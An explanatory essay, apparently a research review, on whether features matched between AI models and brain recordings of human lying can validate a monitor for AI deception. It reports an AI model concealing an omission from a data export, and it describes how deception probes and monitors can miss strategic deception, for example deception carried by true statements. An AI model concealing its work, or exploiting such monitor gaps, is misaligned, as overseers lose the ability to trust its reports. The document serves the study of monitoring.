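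The result also makes the premise easier to check. Paris and Finn trained decoders to find out which features of language the useful directions carried, and researchers could look for deception in the same way if they had recordings from a suitable task. Directions learned from some participants worked well for others but less well on a different dataset, partly because the material differed. The directions that matter when people listen to a podcast may therefore differ from those that matter when they play poker.

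Stricter controls can also make apparent matches disappear. *Do Language Models Align with Brains?* (Jia, 2026) compared language models with random features of the same size and with the models' own features shifted in time so that they no longer lined up with the words. Of 414 comparisons, 196 beat a baseline of simple properties, but none also beat the best of the harder controls. The procedure could produce a positive result, since it detected a signal that Jia had planted in simulated data. However, the predictions were poor to begin with, correlating positively with the brain recordings in only 35 of the 414 comparisons. The study therefore can't show that the stronger matches in other papers would disappear too.

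*Cross-lingual brain-language model alignment is robust but challenges hierarchical and computational accounts* (2026) found that, across the whole brain, model layers that represent words in context did not outperform a strong representation of the words' separate meanings. This is a serious problem for a concept like deception, because whether "the shop is closed" is a lie depends on what the speaker knows. A match that the separate meanings of the words can explain therefore gives no evidence of deception.

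Researchers also don't agree on why models and brains match. *Abstraction Induces the Brain Alignment of Language and Speech Models* (2026) describes the reasons as unclear. It cites earlier work that considers the match a side effect of very general representations, which models and brains both learn from similar input. If that work is right, a model could match brain recordings from a deception task using the same general representations it uses for other tasks.

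Better ways of comparing could rule out some of these explanations. An ordinary encoding model can fit well even when the AI model has features with no counterpart in the brain. Thobani, Sagastuy-Brena and colleagues (2025), in *Model-brain comparison using inter-animal transforms*, propose predicting in both directions, from model to brain and back. They also use the strictest kind of mapping that still works between the brains of two subjects. The AI model then has to match a subject's brain as well as another subject's brain would.

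One method for comparing models with brains distinguished different brain areas while matching the same area across subjects, and it favoured one family of models of the visual cortex. This shows that researchers can combine accurate prediction with a demanding test of mechanism. But if participants were only following an instruction, a model could pass even this test by representing how people follow instructions.

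### Is the feature at work when an AI system deceives?

The developer wants to monitor an AI agent at work, but the feature comes from a comparison with people in a scanner. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (2026) warns researchers who find a mechanism inside a model not to assume that it also operates in the scientific domain the model describes. It recommends treating the mechanism as a hypothesis and testing it independently in that domain. The developer's inference from the brain to an AI system's behaviour calls for the same caution.

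People who lie on cue contradict a known fact, but GPT-6 Astra did not need to do so to conceal what it had left out of its data export. A feature that predicted brain activity during instructed lies might therefore have stayed inactive while Astra concealed the omission.

Even if the task misses the concept, the matching feature might still be useful for monitoring. Language models learn about deception largely from what people have written, so a model might well use the same representation when it reads about a lie and when it tells one. Researchers can test this by checking whether the feature becomes active when the model is known to deceive, and whether suppressing the feature changes what the model does. But the evidence for monitoring would then come from experiments on the model. The brain data would have helped researchers pick a promising candidate from thousands of features, which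 is useful but much less than validation.

### What artificial tasks can test

In 1983, the psychologist Douglas Mook defended artificial experiments against the complaint that their results don't generalise to real life. He argued that researchers often aim to test what a theory predicts will happen in the laboratory, not to generalise. An experiment may also be interesting because it shows that something can happen, even if it rarely does.

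Chow (1987), in *Science, Ecological Validity and Experimentation*, took the argument further with the example of a wet freeway. It might have rained, or somebody might have washed the road. To decide between these explanations, you could check for water on the streets of a nearby town or on the leaves at the top of a ten-metre tree. The streets are much more like the freeway, but Chow points out that both explanations can account for wet streets, while only rain readily accounts for wet leaves. Chow concludes that insisting on resemblance can make an experiment less useful.

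This fits the calculation with Bayes' theorem, where a match was informative only if rival explanations made it unlikely. It also shows that an artificial task can still be a good one. The game that compared lies with selfish requests was very artificial, but it could separate two explanations that a lifelike negotiation would have mixed together.

Henson (2006) describes a similar use of brain scans, which he calls forward inference. Researchers compare patterns of activity to decide between two theories, without having to assign a mental process to each region. For example, one theory holds that a chosen lie is an instructed lie with a decision added. If the two kinds of lie produced different patterns, and not the same pattern with some extra activity, that would be evidence against the theory.

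But Mook's argument doesn't cover the developer's proposal, because monitoring an AI system means applying a laboratory result outside the laboratory. *Promises and Perils of Experimentation* similarly argues that an experiment need not generalise if it tests a theory, but must if researchers use it to develop theories or advise policymakers.

The same paper describes how a theory and its experiments can support each other without explaining much outside the laboratory. Researchers develop a theory from what they observe in an experiment, then use the theory to design further experiments. A theory of lying as the suppression of truth could arise this way, because instructed lies require suppression and researchers who accept the theory have good reason to keep using them. If an AI model then matched the brain recordings, the match would seem to confirm the theory, even though it depended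 on the same kind of task.

Researchers can also defend simple tasks by arguing that they isolate components. The first premise then becomes weaker, for instance that the task makes people hold back a true answer. This is much easier to accept, but it also supports a weaker conclusion. A developer could monitor a model for holding back true answers, but the monitor might raise an alarm when the model protects a user's password and miss a model that misleads someone with true statements.

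Matching several components would not be enough to show deception either. A model might withhold answers, track what others believe and work out who gains, much as people do, but never combine these abilities to mislead anyone.

### Do hard tasks force brains and models to agree?

Two systems can behave alike but work differently inside, as Da Pelo and colleagues objected about Centaur. But Yamins and Nayebi (2026) argue in *Contravariance Theory* that the number of possible internal organisations shrinks as the task gets harder. A very hard task may have so few solutions that any two systems that solve it must be similar inside.

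They proved versions of this for artificial networks. Suppose a linear map can translate one network's activity into another's at two neighbouring layers. In general, this doesn't mean that individual units correspond, because the map can mix them. But a common type of unit outputs zero for negative inputs and passes positive inputs on unchanged, so its response has a kink at zero. A linear map can't remove the kink. If both networks need it to solve the task, they need units that bend in the same places. The theorem gives a minimum for the share of units that correspond:

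share of matching units ≥ m / d

where d is the number of units in the layer, and m is the smallest number whose kinks the layer must use to solve the task. Suppose a layer has 1,000 units. A hard task that requires 900 of them guarantees that at least 90% correspond. An easy task that requires 20 guarantees only 2%. (The numbers are invented.)

A further theorem concerns "zippering", in which agreement between two networks at a late layer almost always extends back through the earlier layers. The theorem applies when each layer is minimal, meaning roughly that it has no redundant units. Yamins and Nayebi conclude that similarity between brains and well-trained networks is probably inevitable for hard enough tasks, and that the choice of comparison method then matters little.

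This is the best theoretical reason to hope that a match reveals a shared mechanism, but it assumes that both systems are close to minimal and that learning doesn't lead them to the rare exceptions. Nobody has confirmed either assumption for brains. Yamins and Nayebi speculate that minimal brains would save energy, and they name both assumptions as important subjects for future work. They also proved approximate versions of the result for networks that agree imperfectly, but the guarantee weakens as the disagreement grows. The brain scores reported for moral judgment are far from close agreement.

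The theory also counts against the laboratory tasks used in the recordings. Answering "no" because a colour means "lie" is so easy that a vast number of different systems could do it. Yamins and Nayebi draw the same lesson for experiments in general, and advise neuroscientists to replace highly simplified tasks with complex ones that use natural material.

Another difficulty is that the theorems are about two solutions to the same task, but a person bluffing at poker and a model reading a transcript of the game have different tasks. Even if both tasks are hard, it doesn't follow that the person and the model solve them in the same way.

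### Similar worlds, similar representations

In *The Umwelt Representation Hypothesis*, Bosch, Sommers and colleagues (2026) propose that two systems have similar representations to the extent that they face similar constraints, including their senses, goals, resources and the material they learn from. They reject the idea that all capable systems converge on one best representation of reality. "Umwelt" is the biologist Jakob von Uexküll's term for the world as a particular animal perceives it. For example, bees see ultraviolet patterns on flowers that people can't see, because those patterns matter to bees.

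One explanation for the matches found so far is that the worlds of people and AI models overlap heavily. Vision models, for example, learn from photographs that people took, sorted into categories that people named. Where people and models face different constraints, their representations often differ systematically. Most conventionally trained vision models recognise objects largely by texture, while people rely more on overall shape.

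Both theories can be partly right. Bosch and colleagues mainly oppose the claim that systems converge whatever their task, which Yamins and Nayebi distinguish from their own theory. A hard task may have few solutions, and a system's circumstances determine which task it has to solve. The disagreement matters most when someone expects a match on one task to carry over to a system with a different body, history and interests.

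A person and a language model face some of the same constraints when they deceive. Both have to anticipate what an audience will believe, so their representations of other people's beliefs might be similar. But people also learn to deceive among friends and rivals who remember being cheated, while most language models have no lasting reputation. On the Umwelt hypothesis, we should therefore expect their representations of what a lie puts at risk to be less similar. We should also expect a model that has learned by negotiating with people over long periods to match human deceivers better than one that has only read about negotiation.

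### When a sound representation fails to match

A task that misses the concept can also lead researchers to reject a model that represents it. Suppose a model distinguishes between deceiving someone and saying something false on request. If the task uses instructed lies, the model would represent them as obedience, and its representation of deception would stay largely inactive. A cruder model that marks every false statement might predict the brain recordings better.

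Suppose the probability of a match is 0.4 for a model with the concept and 0.6 for one without it. If the probability that the model has the concept again starts at 0.30, a match lowers it to 0.22 and a failure to match raises it to 0.39. A developer who read a match as evidence of the concept, as is usual, would keep the model that is less likely to have it.

Noisy recordings and real differences between people and AI systems can also produce false rejections. If Bosch and colleagues are right that such differences are often useful adaptations, a model could represent deception accurately but organise it differently from a human brain. The mismatch would then give us good reason to doubt that the model thinks about deception as people do, but little reason to stop using its representation to detect deception.

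### Deception probes have the same problem

AI researchers who look for deception without brain data also have to check whether they have measured intent or just false statements. In a position paper, *Anthropomorphic Misalignment Research Needs Stronger Evidence*, Gupta, Nutter and colleagues (2026) tested two probes, simple classifiers that other researchers had trained to detect deception from the internal activity of the language model Llama 3.3 70B. One probe was trained using instructions to complete facts truthfully or falsely, and the other using role-played characters with a reason to lie. Gupta and colleagues applied both to harmless cases such as sarcasm, a game of giving only wrong answers, and an actor reciting a character's false excuse. The probes wrongly classified 87 to 100% of these as deceptive. Their error rates were below 36% when the model paraphrased or translated someone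 else's lie, so false content alone doesn't explain the mistakes. The role-play framing may also have contributed. When the model spoke as a medieval peasant with mistaken beliefs, one probe was wrong 96% of the time and the other 4%. Gupta and colleagues caution that other probes and models might give different results. But a probe that classifies an actor's line as a lie could easily match brain recordings of people who were also saying false things because someone had told them to.

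## Do more lifelike experiments solve the problem?

If a task requires only false answers, no statistical method can find deception in the brain recordings. The obvious remedy is to record people in more lifelike situations. Researchers have argued about this for decades, and in 2026 several groups compared AI models with brain recordings of people playing games or following stories. The matches are small and seem to reflect what people were seeing or reading more than what they were planning.

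### Starting from natural situations

Nastase, Goldstein and Hasson (2020) argue in *Keep it real* that brain researchers should study natural situations first, then use controlled experiments to test the ideas that result. Their main reason is that the things an experimenter holds constant usually interact in everyday life. To recognise a friend in the street, the brain has to cope with changes in light, movement and expression all at once. An experiment with still, evenly lit faces removes this difficulty, so it may reveal little about how the brain overcomes it.

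They give working memory as another example. In a common laboratory test, participants see an item, remember it during a pause, and then say whether a new item matches it. The task itself separates remembering from perceiving and deciding. Someone reading a story has to combine each word with everything that came before, so the usual division between memory and processing no longer holds. Something similar could be true of lying. An instructed lie separates holding back the truth from choosing what to conceal, but a person in a real negotiation may do both at once while watching the other side's reaction.

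Nastase and colleagues argue that machine learning supports the case for more lifelike experiments, because face-recognition networks succeeded by training on huge numbers of uncontrolled photographs and would have failed badly if trained only on a tightly controlled set. They also favour Brunswik's representative design, which for deception would mean sampling the lies people tell, in roughly the proportions in which they tell them.

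### Building models from simple material

*In praise of artifice* (Rust and Movshon, 2005) argues for the opposite order, in which researchers use artificial stimuli to build a model and natural ones to test it. The evidence comes from the primary visual cortex, the first part of the cortex to process what the eyes see. In 1985, the standard model of its cells passed an image through one or two filters, each tuned to features such as an edge at a certain angle. By 2005, researchers had found five important things that the model left out, all with simple stimuli such as bars and gratings and none with natural images. For example, a cell's response depends on what recently appeared in the part of the scene it covers, and on what appears just outside that part.

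The two sides interpret the same failure differently. Nastase and colleagues quote a well-known estimate that researchers understood only 10 to 20% of how this area works under normal conditions. Its proponents partly blamed unrepresentative stimuli. Rust and Movshon reply that the models that predicted responses to natural scenes so poorly were mostly variants of the 1985 model. These models lacked mechanisms that researchers already knew about, so their failure is weak evidence that artificial stimuli are inadequate. In the same journal issue, Felsen and Dan (2005, *A natural approach to studying vision*) note that a growing number of researchers nevertheless doubted whether simple stimuli were enough.

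Rust and Movshon's other objection, which matters more for deception, is that features of natural material tend to occur together, so it is hard to tell which of them a cell responds to. Suppose researchers recorded car dealers during real sales, and the dealers lied mainly when the car was expensive and the buyer seemed suspicious. A model that used only the price could predict brain activity during the lies. Recording more sales wouldn't help unless some dealers also lied about cheap cars or told the truth about expensive ones.

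Both sides accept that research needs natural and controlled material, and they disagree mainly about which should come first. Rust and Movshon concede that natural stimuli may be the best or only way to start studying higher brain areas whose circuits nobody understands. Deception and planning depend heavily on such areas, so by their reasoning, recordings of lifelike deception and planning could be a reasonable place to begin, as long as controlled experiments follow.

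### Learning the rules of an unknown game

Tomov, Tsividis and colleagues (2023), in *The neural architecture of theory-based reinforcement learning*, scanned people's brains while they learned unfamiliar video games. These recordings have since provided the richest test of AI models on a task that involves goals. Thirty-two people each played six games with nine levels per game, according to *Reason to Play* (Botos, Kumar and colleagues, 2026). The objects were coloured squares, and players had to find out for themselves what each one did and how to win.

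In a game called Bait, for example, the player must collect a key and reach a door. Stepping into a hole is fatal, but pushing a box into the hole fills it. In later levels, filling the wrong holes can make it impossible to win, so the order of the steps matters. Each level lasted 60 seconds and restarted whenever the player won or lost. When the time ran out, the next level began, even if the player had never won. Players could earn a bonus for their best winning score on a randomly chosen level.

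Playing these games is closer to pursuing a goal than doing the two-step task is. Players had to discover what counted as success, work out smaller steps towards it and change their plan when a step failed. They also played other games between the early and late levels of each game, so they had to remember its rules. However, they never had to return to an unfinished goal, and the designers had decided what counted as winning.

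Tomov and colleagues analysed the recordings using a program that learns a "theory" of each game, a set of rules about what the objects do. They found evidence that the prefrontal cortex represents such a theory. They also found related activity in the prefrontal cortex and in areas involved in vision when the theory changed. This claim about planning is more specific than most studies of short reward tasks can support, because a player can use a theory of a game to predict what would happen after a move they have not yet tried.

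### Models that play like people

Botos and colleagues tested eight reasoning models (language models that write out their reasoning before they answer). The models received each screen as text listing the objects' colours and positions. Like the human players, they had to learn the rules by playing.

The models needed about as many moves as people did to win a level for the first time. On a measure of how much two sets of results differ, where 0 means they are identical, the most human-like model scored 0.28. Two reinforcement-learning agents, which learn by trial and error, scored 3.07 and 3.22. The models differed more from people after the first win. People typically needed 32 moves to win the same level again, while the models typically needed between 45 and 88, partly because some of them repeated their first winning route, including its detours.

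This performance depended on written reasoning. DeepSeek V3.2 won 65% of its levels with it and 18% without it. But when Botos and colleagues compared the models with the brain, the models neither reasoned in writing nor played the game themselves. Each model received a description of what a human player was seeing at a given moment, together with earlier moments from the same game, and the researchers saved its internal activity before it produced any output.

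This comparison used 21 of the 32 players, since the other 11 gave similar results in a check. The regression also included the buttons the player pressed, the game and level, and the time. The reported scores count only what the model's activity added to these, so a model could not gain much by predicting button presses, as Centaur may have done.

In visual areas, the best models reached correlations of about 0.07 to 0.10, while the reinforcement-learning agents stayed below 0.015. The models were also roughly ten times better in the other regions, but the scores there were lower, at around 0.04 in two frontal and parietal areas. A correlation of 0.10 corresponds to 1% of the variance and a correlation of 0.04 to less than 0.2%, so the models' advantage is large only relative to the agents' very low scores.

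Trained models scored more than six times as high as untrained copies, so the match depended on what the models had learned. It also depended on timing, since scores fell substantially when the researchers shuffled the order of moments within a game.

Two other changes made little difference. Halving the record of earlier moments left the score of the one model tested almost unchanged, and cutting it to a tenth lowered the score only modestly. For three of the models, scores were similar whether the instructions listed only the available moves, added general hints, or gave the complete rules.

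The last result is the most informative about planning. Two players who see the same screen should plan different routes if only one of them knows that a box will fill a hole. If the match had depended on how the model understood the game, telling it the rules should have changed the score. Botos and colleagues conclude that the match reflects how the models represent the current state of the game, rather than learning or planning.

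Their conclusion is reasonable, though with scores this low, they could have missed a small contribution from planning. Even saying that the match reflects "the state of the game" may claim too much, because the researchers did not include a separate measure of movement or clutter on the screen, and the scores were highest in visual areas. Some of the match could come from these visual features, as in the film experiment, where object labels predicted activity that motion explained better.

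### Asking a model for its next move

*Brain Alignment of Reasoning and Action Representations from Vision-Language and Action Models* (Oota, Khandelwal and colleagues, 2026) analysed the same recordings, using all 32 players, and its results seem more favourable to planning. The models were given images of the game instead of descriptions. Two were general models for images and text. Two others, called large action models, had further training in operating software, such as finding the right thing to click.

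The models saw the images either without text or with one of two prompts. With the action prompt, the model had to give the next move and the reason for it. With the reasoning prompt, it had to go through the objects, their positions, and possible threats and goals before recommending a move. The main image-and-text model's average score over the whole cortex was 0.029 without a prompt and 0.047 with one. The main action model's score rose from 0.027 to 0.045. Measures taken from the theory-learning program scored 0.013.

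The prompts helped most in a group of frontal, parietal and motor areas. The gains below are averages of the figures Oota and colleagues report for individual regions.

| Model and brain areas | Gain from prompts | Score with prompts |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Image-and-text model, early visual | 0.010 | 0.047 |
| Image-and-text model, frontal, parietal and motor | 0.022 | 0.050 |
| Action model, early visual | 0.013 | 0.045 |
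| Action model, frontal, parietal and motor | 0.034 | 0.051 |

A prompt raised the scores more than twice as much in the frontal, parietal and motor areas as in the visual areas, which brought the two groups to nearly the same final score. Oota and colleagues limit their claim to the gains and do not say that the models match frontal areas best.

The gains could mean that the prompts made the models represent goals and options more as players do. But a model that has to name the next move may also predict which button the player is about to press, and the study did not control for button presses. A classifier could identify a player's most common action from the models' activity with 34 to 36% accuracy, compared with 17% by chance. The action model's largest gain in this group (0.057) was in the supplementary motor area, which helps to prepare movements. The action model also scored highest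 with a prompt that asked only for the name of a key. Oota and colleagues acknowledge the problem and don't treat the result as direct evidence of motor planning.

They did show that adding just any text is not enough. Scrambled sentences, questions about colour and requests to describe the scene generally gave weaker scores (about 0.006 to 0.029) than the two main prompts.

### How far the two game studies agree

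Both studies found that general-purpose models predicted players' brain activity better than agents trained on the games, and both found very low correlations. The studies differ on how much better the general-purpose models did than the theory-learning program. Botos and colleagues report a roughly tenfold lead over a representation of the program's theory. In the other study, the image-and-text model led measures from the program by 0.034, but correcting for the similarity between successive brain measurements reduced the lead to 0.006 to 0.009, depending on the layer. The two groups described the program's activity differently, which may explain part of the discrepancy.

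The results on prompts from Botos and colleagues and from Oota and colleagues may be compatible, though they look contradictory. Botos and colleagues varied how much they told the model about the rules, but even their shortest instructions included the possible moves and how to answer, so the model always had a move to choose. Oota and colleagues compared giving a model such a task with giving it no text at all. Perhaps asking a model to choose a move changes how well it matches the brain, while telling it more about the game does not.

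Button presses could also explain the difference, since only Botos and colleagues controlled for them. Repeating the comparison between prompts and no prompts while controlling for button presses would help show whether they do. Neither study shows that a model and a player plan alike, because neither compared the brain with a model that was playing the game.

Oota and colleagues made a small attempt to include written reasoning, using the model Qwen3.5. The model's activity scored 0.012 at the end of the reasoning and 0.031 at the end of the final answer. Averaging over the whole reasoning passage gave 0.036. The result therefore depends on how researchers summarise a long chain of reasoning, and nobody yet knows which summary suits a player who thinks for a few seconds and then acts. *Encoding neural representations of time-continuous stimulus-response transformations in the human brain*,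 a separate study of arcade games, also describes brain activity during interactive tasks as difficult to capture.

### Specialists and the brain areas that match them

Stories are easier to study than games because every participant hears the same words. In *Cognitive Expert Language Models Better Align with the Corresponding Brain Systems*, Sourati, Wu and colleagues (2026) used brain recordings of people listening to or reading stories and other texts to test whether a model's match to brain activity can be specific to one kind of content. They made six specialised versions of a language model, for sensory, spatial, numerical, reasoning, social and abstract content. They instructed some versions to focus on their subject and gave others extra training on it.

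For each topic, the researchers used a database of earlier brain studies to find the brain areas most associated with it. They then ranked the six specialists by how much better each predicted activity inside those areas than outside. If specialisation made no difference, the specialist matching the topic would be equally likely to take any rank from 1 to 6, so its average rank would be 3.5. In the clearest case, the matching specialists averaged about 1.9.

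The researchers repeated this with three base models, two ways of specialising them and three sets of recordings, from 3, 49 and 10 people. For the 10-person set, they used five brain networks instead of the six regions. The matching specialists ranked above chance in all 18 combinations, and the result was statistically significant in 12. This result is more specific than that of the study of moral judgments, in which models predicted areas associated with morality no better than visual areas.

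But the differences in brain score were tiny. In its own areas, the matching specialist beat the others by about 0.0002 to 0.0065 on average. Across the whole brain, specialising the models raised the score among the 49 people by only 0.1% with instructions and 1.0% with training. Neither change was significant, so the whole-brain average alone would not have revealed the effect.

Sourati and colleagues checked whether any change to a model would have the same effect. They created false specialists by instructing models to be experts in subjects such as restoring typewriters, or by training them on text rewritten in pirate English. They also trained six copies on the same mixture of subjects. In 14 of the 18 combinations, the real specialists did better than at least 95% of the possible results for these six copies.

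Vocabulary explains part of the result. In seven of nine comparisons, the instructed specialists did better than models given only a list of words from the subject. In the other two, the word lists did as well or better. A specialist in deception would need the same check, because words such as "fraud" and "secret" could shift the model's activity even if the model did not represent who was deceiving whom.

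The category "social" is also broad enough to cover both comforting a friend and cheating one, so a match with social areas can't show that a model represents deception. The study makes it more plausible that researchers could find a match for deception if they had recordings in which deception varied separately from other social content.

### Hearing about a liar

A story could include deception without anyone in the laboratory having to lie, but the listener only follows the deception rather than deceiving anyone. Shamay-Tsoory and Mendelsohn (2019), in *Real-Life Neuroscience*, distinguish limits on the situation from limits on the person. A story provides a meaningful situation, unlike a list of unrelated words, but the participant still can't affect what happens.

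In Shakespeare's *Othello*, Iago convinces Othello that his wife is unfaithful. The audience knows this is false because Iago tells them his plans. They follow what Othello believes and may dread what he will do, but unlike Iago, most of them want him to discover the truth. They also don't have to choose the next lie, remember earlier ones, watch for signs of suspicion or answer Othello's awkward questions.

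The timing can differ as well. A liar knows about the lie before speaking, but in many stories the audience learns of it only when another character exposes it. The audience's brain activity related to the deception might then appear at the moment of discovery, long after the lie.

A language model that reads the same story is also a spectator, so the comparison is fair. A match could be evidence that the model follows other people's deceptions as human readers do. That would be relevant to a model that checks messages for fraud, but it would be much weaker evidence about what happens inside a model that is itself deceiving someone. The game studies had a different problem, because the people were playing and the models were only watching them.

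### What lifelike recordings cost

When players can act freely, every recording is different. Botos and colleagues found that on the first level of Bait, half the players had done something unique within about four moves. On nearly all levels, almost every player had diverged from the others within 10 to 15 moves. A second attempt by the same player doesn't count as a repetition either, because the player has learned something from the first.

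Without repetitions, the researchers could not estimate a noise ceiling in the usual way. A score of 0.10 might be half of what any model could achieve on these recordings, or a small fraction of it. In some regions, their scores were similar to those from an earlier study of people listening to stories. That suggests the scores are normal for such research, but it doesn't show how much they could improve.

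They suggest having players repeat levels they have already mastered, which should reduce the effect of learning. They also suggest showing players a replay of their own game. The screen would be the same, but the player would no longer have to decide anything, so differences in brain activity between playing and watching would reflect acting more than seeing. A similar replay could help in a study of bluffing, although players who watch their own bluff already know whether it worked.

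Another drawback is that a lifelike task involves many mental processes at once. The games required players to find routes, react quickly, infer rules and predict what other characters would do. When a model predicts the brain activity well, nobody can tell which of these processes is responsible. Players also finished 24% of the levels without a win, and Botos and colleagues warn that those recordings may mix exploration with confusion. They recommend pairs of games that are identical except for one demand, such as spatial planning. They are in effect asking for control tasks, much as Rust and Movshon would, even though they used one of the most natural tasks available.

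The samples are small too. The game comparisons used 21 and 32 people, and the clearest result for the specialised models came from three. Long recordings can give reliable results about the few people recorded, but three participants can't represent how greatly people differ in how often and how easily they lie.

Nastase and colleagues acknowledge that natural designs have less statistical power for rare events, and most conversations contain few lies. Suppose someone talks freely in a scanner for an hour, with one image every two seconds, and tells five lies. If each lie affects five images, only 25 of the 1,800 images contain signs of deception. The researcher could elicit more lies by making lying more profitable, but then deception and self-interest would again occur together.

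### Two people at once, or one person for months

Some of these problems come from the scanner, which requires people to lie still and usually alone. Nastase and colleagues list several less restrictive techniques, including fNIRS, wearable sensors for the brain's magnetic fields, and continuous recording from electrodes inside the brain. They cite a study that used fNIRS to measure how closely speakers' and listeners' brain activity is linked.

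Recording both people in a negotiation would add data on the listener, the only one who can have the false belief that the deceiver wants to cause. Researchers could look for the moment when the listener becomes suspicious and check whether the speaker's brain activity changes soon afterwards. They would still have to rule out simpler explanations, because two people who hear the same words will show similar activity even if neither influences the other. Comparing each speaker with a listener from a different conversation about the same subject would be a useful control.

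Long recordings would be more useful for studying goals. Some patients have implanted devices that treat epilepsy or movement disorders and can also store brain signals during daily life. Such a device might record brain activity as a person starts a project, abandons it for a week and then resumes it, which is too long for a scanner session. However, treatment again determines where the electrodes go, and a few patients with neurological conditions may not be typical of people in general.

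Researchers would also have to know what the patient was doing at each moment. In a laboratory task, the instructions provide these labels, but in daily life they would have to come from diaries, phone data or recorded conversations. A diary might be good enough for a goal such as finishing a course. It would be less trustworthy for deception, because it would rely on people to admit their lies.

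### Consent and real deceit

Participants in brain research have to consent to the recording. If they know the researchers want to study their lies, they may feel that lying is allowed, as participants in most deception experiments probably do. If the researchers hide the purpose, they are deceiving the participants and need a good justification.

A harder problem is that the person who hears the lie would not have agreed to be part of the experiment. If a participant deceived an employer during a long recording, the researchers would hold evidence of the deception and might have to decide whether to warn the employer. They also could not deliberately put someone's job or marriage at risk to see how the participant's brain responds.

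Researchers therefore stage the consequences. Participants in some moral experiments believed that another person was receiving painful shocks, and those in the card game on reputation believed that their computer opponent was human. If participants suspect the truth, they are no longer making the decision that the researchers wanted to study, and the recording is of something else.

Poker and Diplomacy avoid part of this difficulty, because every player accepts beforehand that the others may deceive them. Players can choose their own deceptions, care about winning and face opponents who remember being deceived. Their consent to being deceived probably removes much of the guilt and fear that accompany a betrayal in ordinary life. But a player who creates a false belief in order to win is still deceiving strategically, because strategic deception does not have to be wrong.

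## What would a convincing test look like?

Researchers can use games such as poker to study strategic deception in the scanner, but they would still have to show that a brain signal reflects the deception and not something else about the game. Psychologists have had a method for this kind of problem since 1959. It doesn't involve an AI model, but researchers have to use it before they compare brains with one.

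### Crossing constructs with methods

Campbell and Fiske (1959), in *Convergent and Discriminant Validation by the Multitrait-Multimethod Matrix*, pointed out that every psychological test combines a construct with a way of measuring it. A questionnaire score for honesty depends both on how honest people are and on how they answer questionnaires. Researchers with only one test can't separate the two. Campbell and Fiske therefore asked for at least two constructs, at least two ways of measuring each, and a correlation for every pair of measures.

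One example comes from a 1930s study in which schoolchildren rated one another's honesty and courtesy, and a word-association test measured the same traits. The honesty ratings had a reliability of 0.80, but they correlated 0.74 with the courtesy ratings and only 0.12 with honesty on the association test. The ratings seem to have depended less on honesty than on something that affected all of them, perhaps how much the children liked each other.

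The grid of correlations supports a measure if it meets four conditions:

1. Two measures of the same construct correlate clearly, even though the methods differ.
2. They correlate more strongly than measures that have neither construct nor method in common.
3. They also correlate more strongly than measures of different constructs that use the same method.
4. The constructs relate to each other in the same pattern whichever method researchers use.

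Campbell and Fiske found that published tests rarely met all four.

### A small grid for deception

Suppose the same people do two tasks in a scanner. In the instructed task, a colour tells them whether to lie or tell the truth to a receiver and, in other rounds, whether to make a selfish or a generous request. In the interactive game they make the same choices freely, for money. For each task, the researcher subtracts the scans of truths from those of lies, and the scans of generous requests from those of selfish ones. This gives four maps of the brain, which the researcher correlates voxel by voxel. (Campbell and Fiske correlated scores across people, but the logic is the same.)

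The correlations below are invented. The pattern in one column supports a deception signal, and the pattern in the other shows only a shared task.

| Pair of maps | What they share | Deception signal | Shared task only |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Deception in both tasks | Construct | 0.55 | 0.20 |
| Selfishness in both tasks | Construct | 0.50 | 0.20 |
| Deception and selfishness, both instructed | Task | 0.30 | 0.60 |
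| Deception and selfishness, both in the game | Task | 0.35 | 0.65 |
| Instructed deception, selfishness in the game | Neither | 0.15 | 0.20 |
| Instructed selfishness, deception in the game | Neither | 0.15 | 0.20 |

In the "deception signal" column, the two deception maps resemble each other more than either resembles a selfishness map. In the other column, maps from the same task are similar regardless of what people were doing, and the two deception maps are no more alike than maps that differ in both task and behavior. A researcher who ran only the game could not tell these cases apart by checking that the lie signal was reliable.

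The grid can also help show whether the lie signal reflects self-interest. If the map for lies in the game correlated 0.50 with the map for instructed selfish requests, much of that signal would probably come from the sender's gain.

Even the favourable pattern would not establish strategic deception, because the lies in both tasks are false statements. Campbell and Fiske recommend using methods that are as different as possible, so a second game in which people mislead each other with true statements would be more useful than the instructed task. They also warn that a grid can only distinguish a construct from the other constructs it includes, so effort, memory and fear of discovery would each need their own measures.

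*Throwing Out the Bathwater but Keeping the Baby* (Marsh, Guo and colleagues, 2026) criticises the original method for mixing real relationships with measurement error and for lacking formal tests. The paper's version corrects for the error and tests each condition statistically, but the paper demonstrates it on data from 18,047 people. A scanner study with a few dozen participants could instead calculate a grid for each person and test whether the same differences appear across people.

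So far, researchers have filled in parts of this grid using different participants and tasks. Lee and colleagues measured both deception and selfishness, but only in games where participants chose freely. Feng and colleagues compared instructed lies with chosen ones, but did not measure selfishness.

### A game that separates false words from deception

The main task should be a game in which the sender chooses whether to mislead, profits from being believed, and faces a receiver who can become suspicious. The game used by Lee and colleagues already has the first two features. A new version could keep the same receiver for a whole block of rounds and sometimes reveal the true payoffs, so that senders have a reputation to protect. The control game would keep the payoffs but replace the claims with requests, as in Lee and colleagues' control game.

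A code could separate deceiving someone from saying something false, which a control with requests can't do. Before some rounds, both players learn that every message will mean its opposite. If the sender then says that option A pays the receiver more, the receiver understands that option B does. To mislead the receiver in these rounds, the sender has to say something literally true.

| Round | Literal words | What the receiver would come to believe |
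| --- | --- | --- |
| Plain truth | True | True |
| Plain lie | False | False |
| Coded truth | False | True |
| Coded lie | True | False |

The researcher averages the two kinds of lie and subtracts the average of the two kinds of truth. Each average includes one literally true message and one literally false one, so the effect of false words and the effort of using the code both cancel out, as long as these effects simply add together. Because the code makes the same sentences occur in both lies and truths, a feature of the AI model that responds only to the words can't distinguish lies from truths.

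Lying may still take more effort than honesty in both kinds of round. Researchers could measure this effort with response times and add honest messages that are hard to work out. They should also vary the size of the reward separately from the difficulty. *Inhibition and cognitive workload during deception about planned behavior* describes an earlier experiment in which people were promised a reward for successful lies and a brain signal showed the reverse of the expected pattern. The participants may have come to see the lie as the correct answer.

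A convincing test also needs to control for timing. In *What Are Large Language Models Mapping to in the Brain?*, Feghhi, Hadidi and colleagues (2024) reanalysed brain recordings of people reading short passages. When they assigned sentences to the training and test sets at random, features that recorded only which sentences had appeared close together predicted brain activity better than the language model GPT2-XL did. These features accounted for 81.5% of what GPT2-XL explained in one experiment and 62.7% in the other. Random assignment also changed which of the model's layers seemed to predict brain activity best. In a deception game, researchers should therefore hold out whole blocks of rounds for testing and report only what the AI model predicts beyond simple features such as timing, sums of money, button presses and individual words.

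### Testing the same mapping in a second task

The AI model should play the game as the sender, with a goal that deception would help it achieve. Researchers can then pair rounds in which the person and the model faced the same payoffs and made the same kind of choice. Using these pairs, they can fit a regression that predicts the person's brain activity from the model's internal activity.

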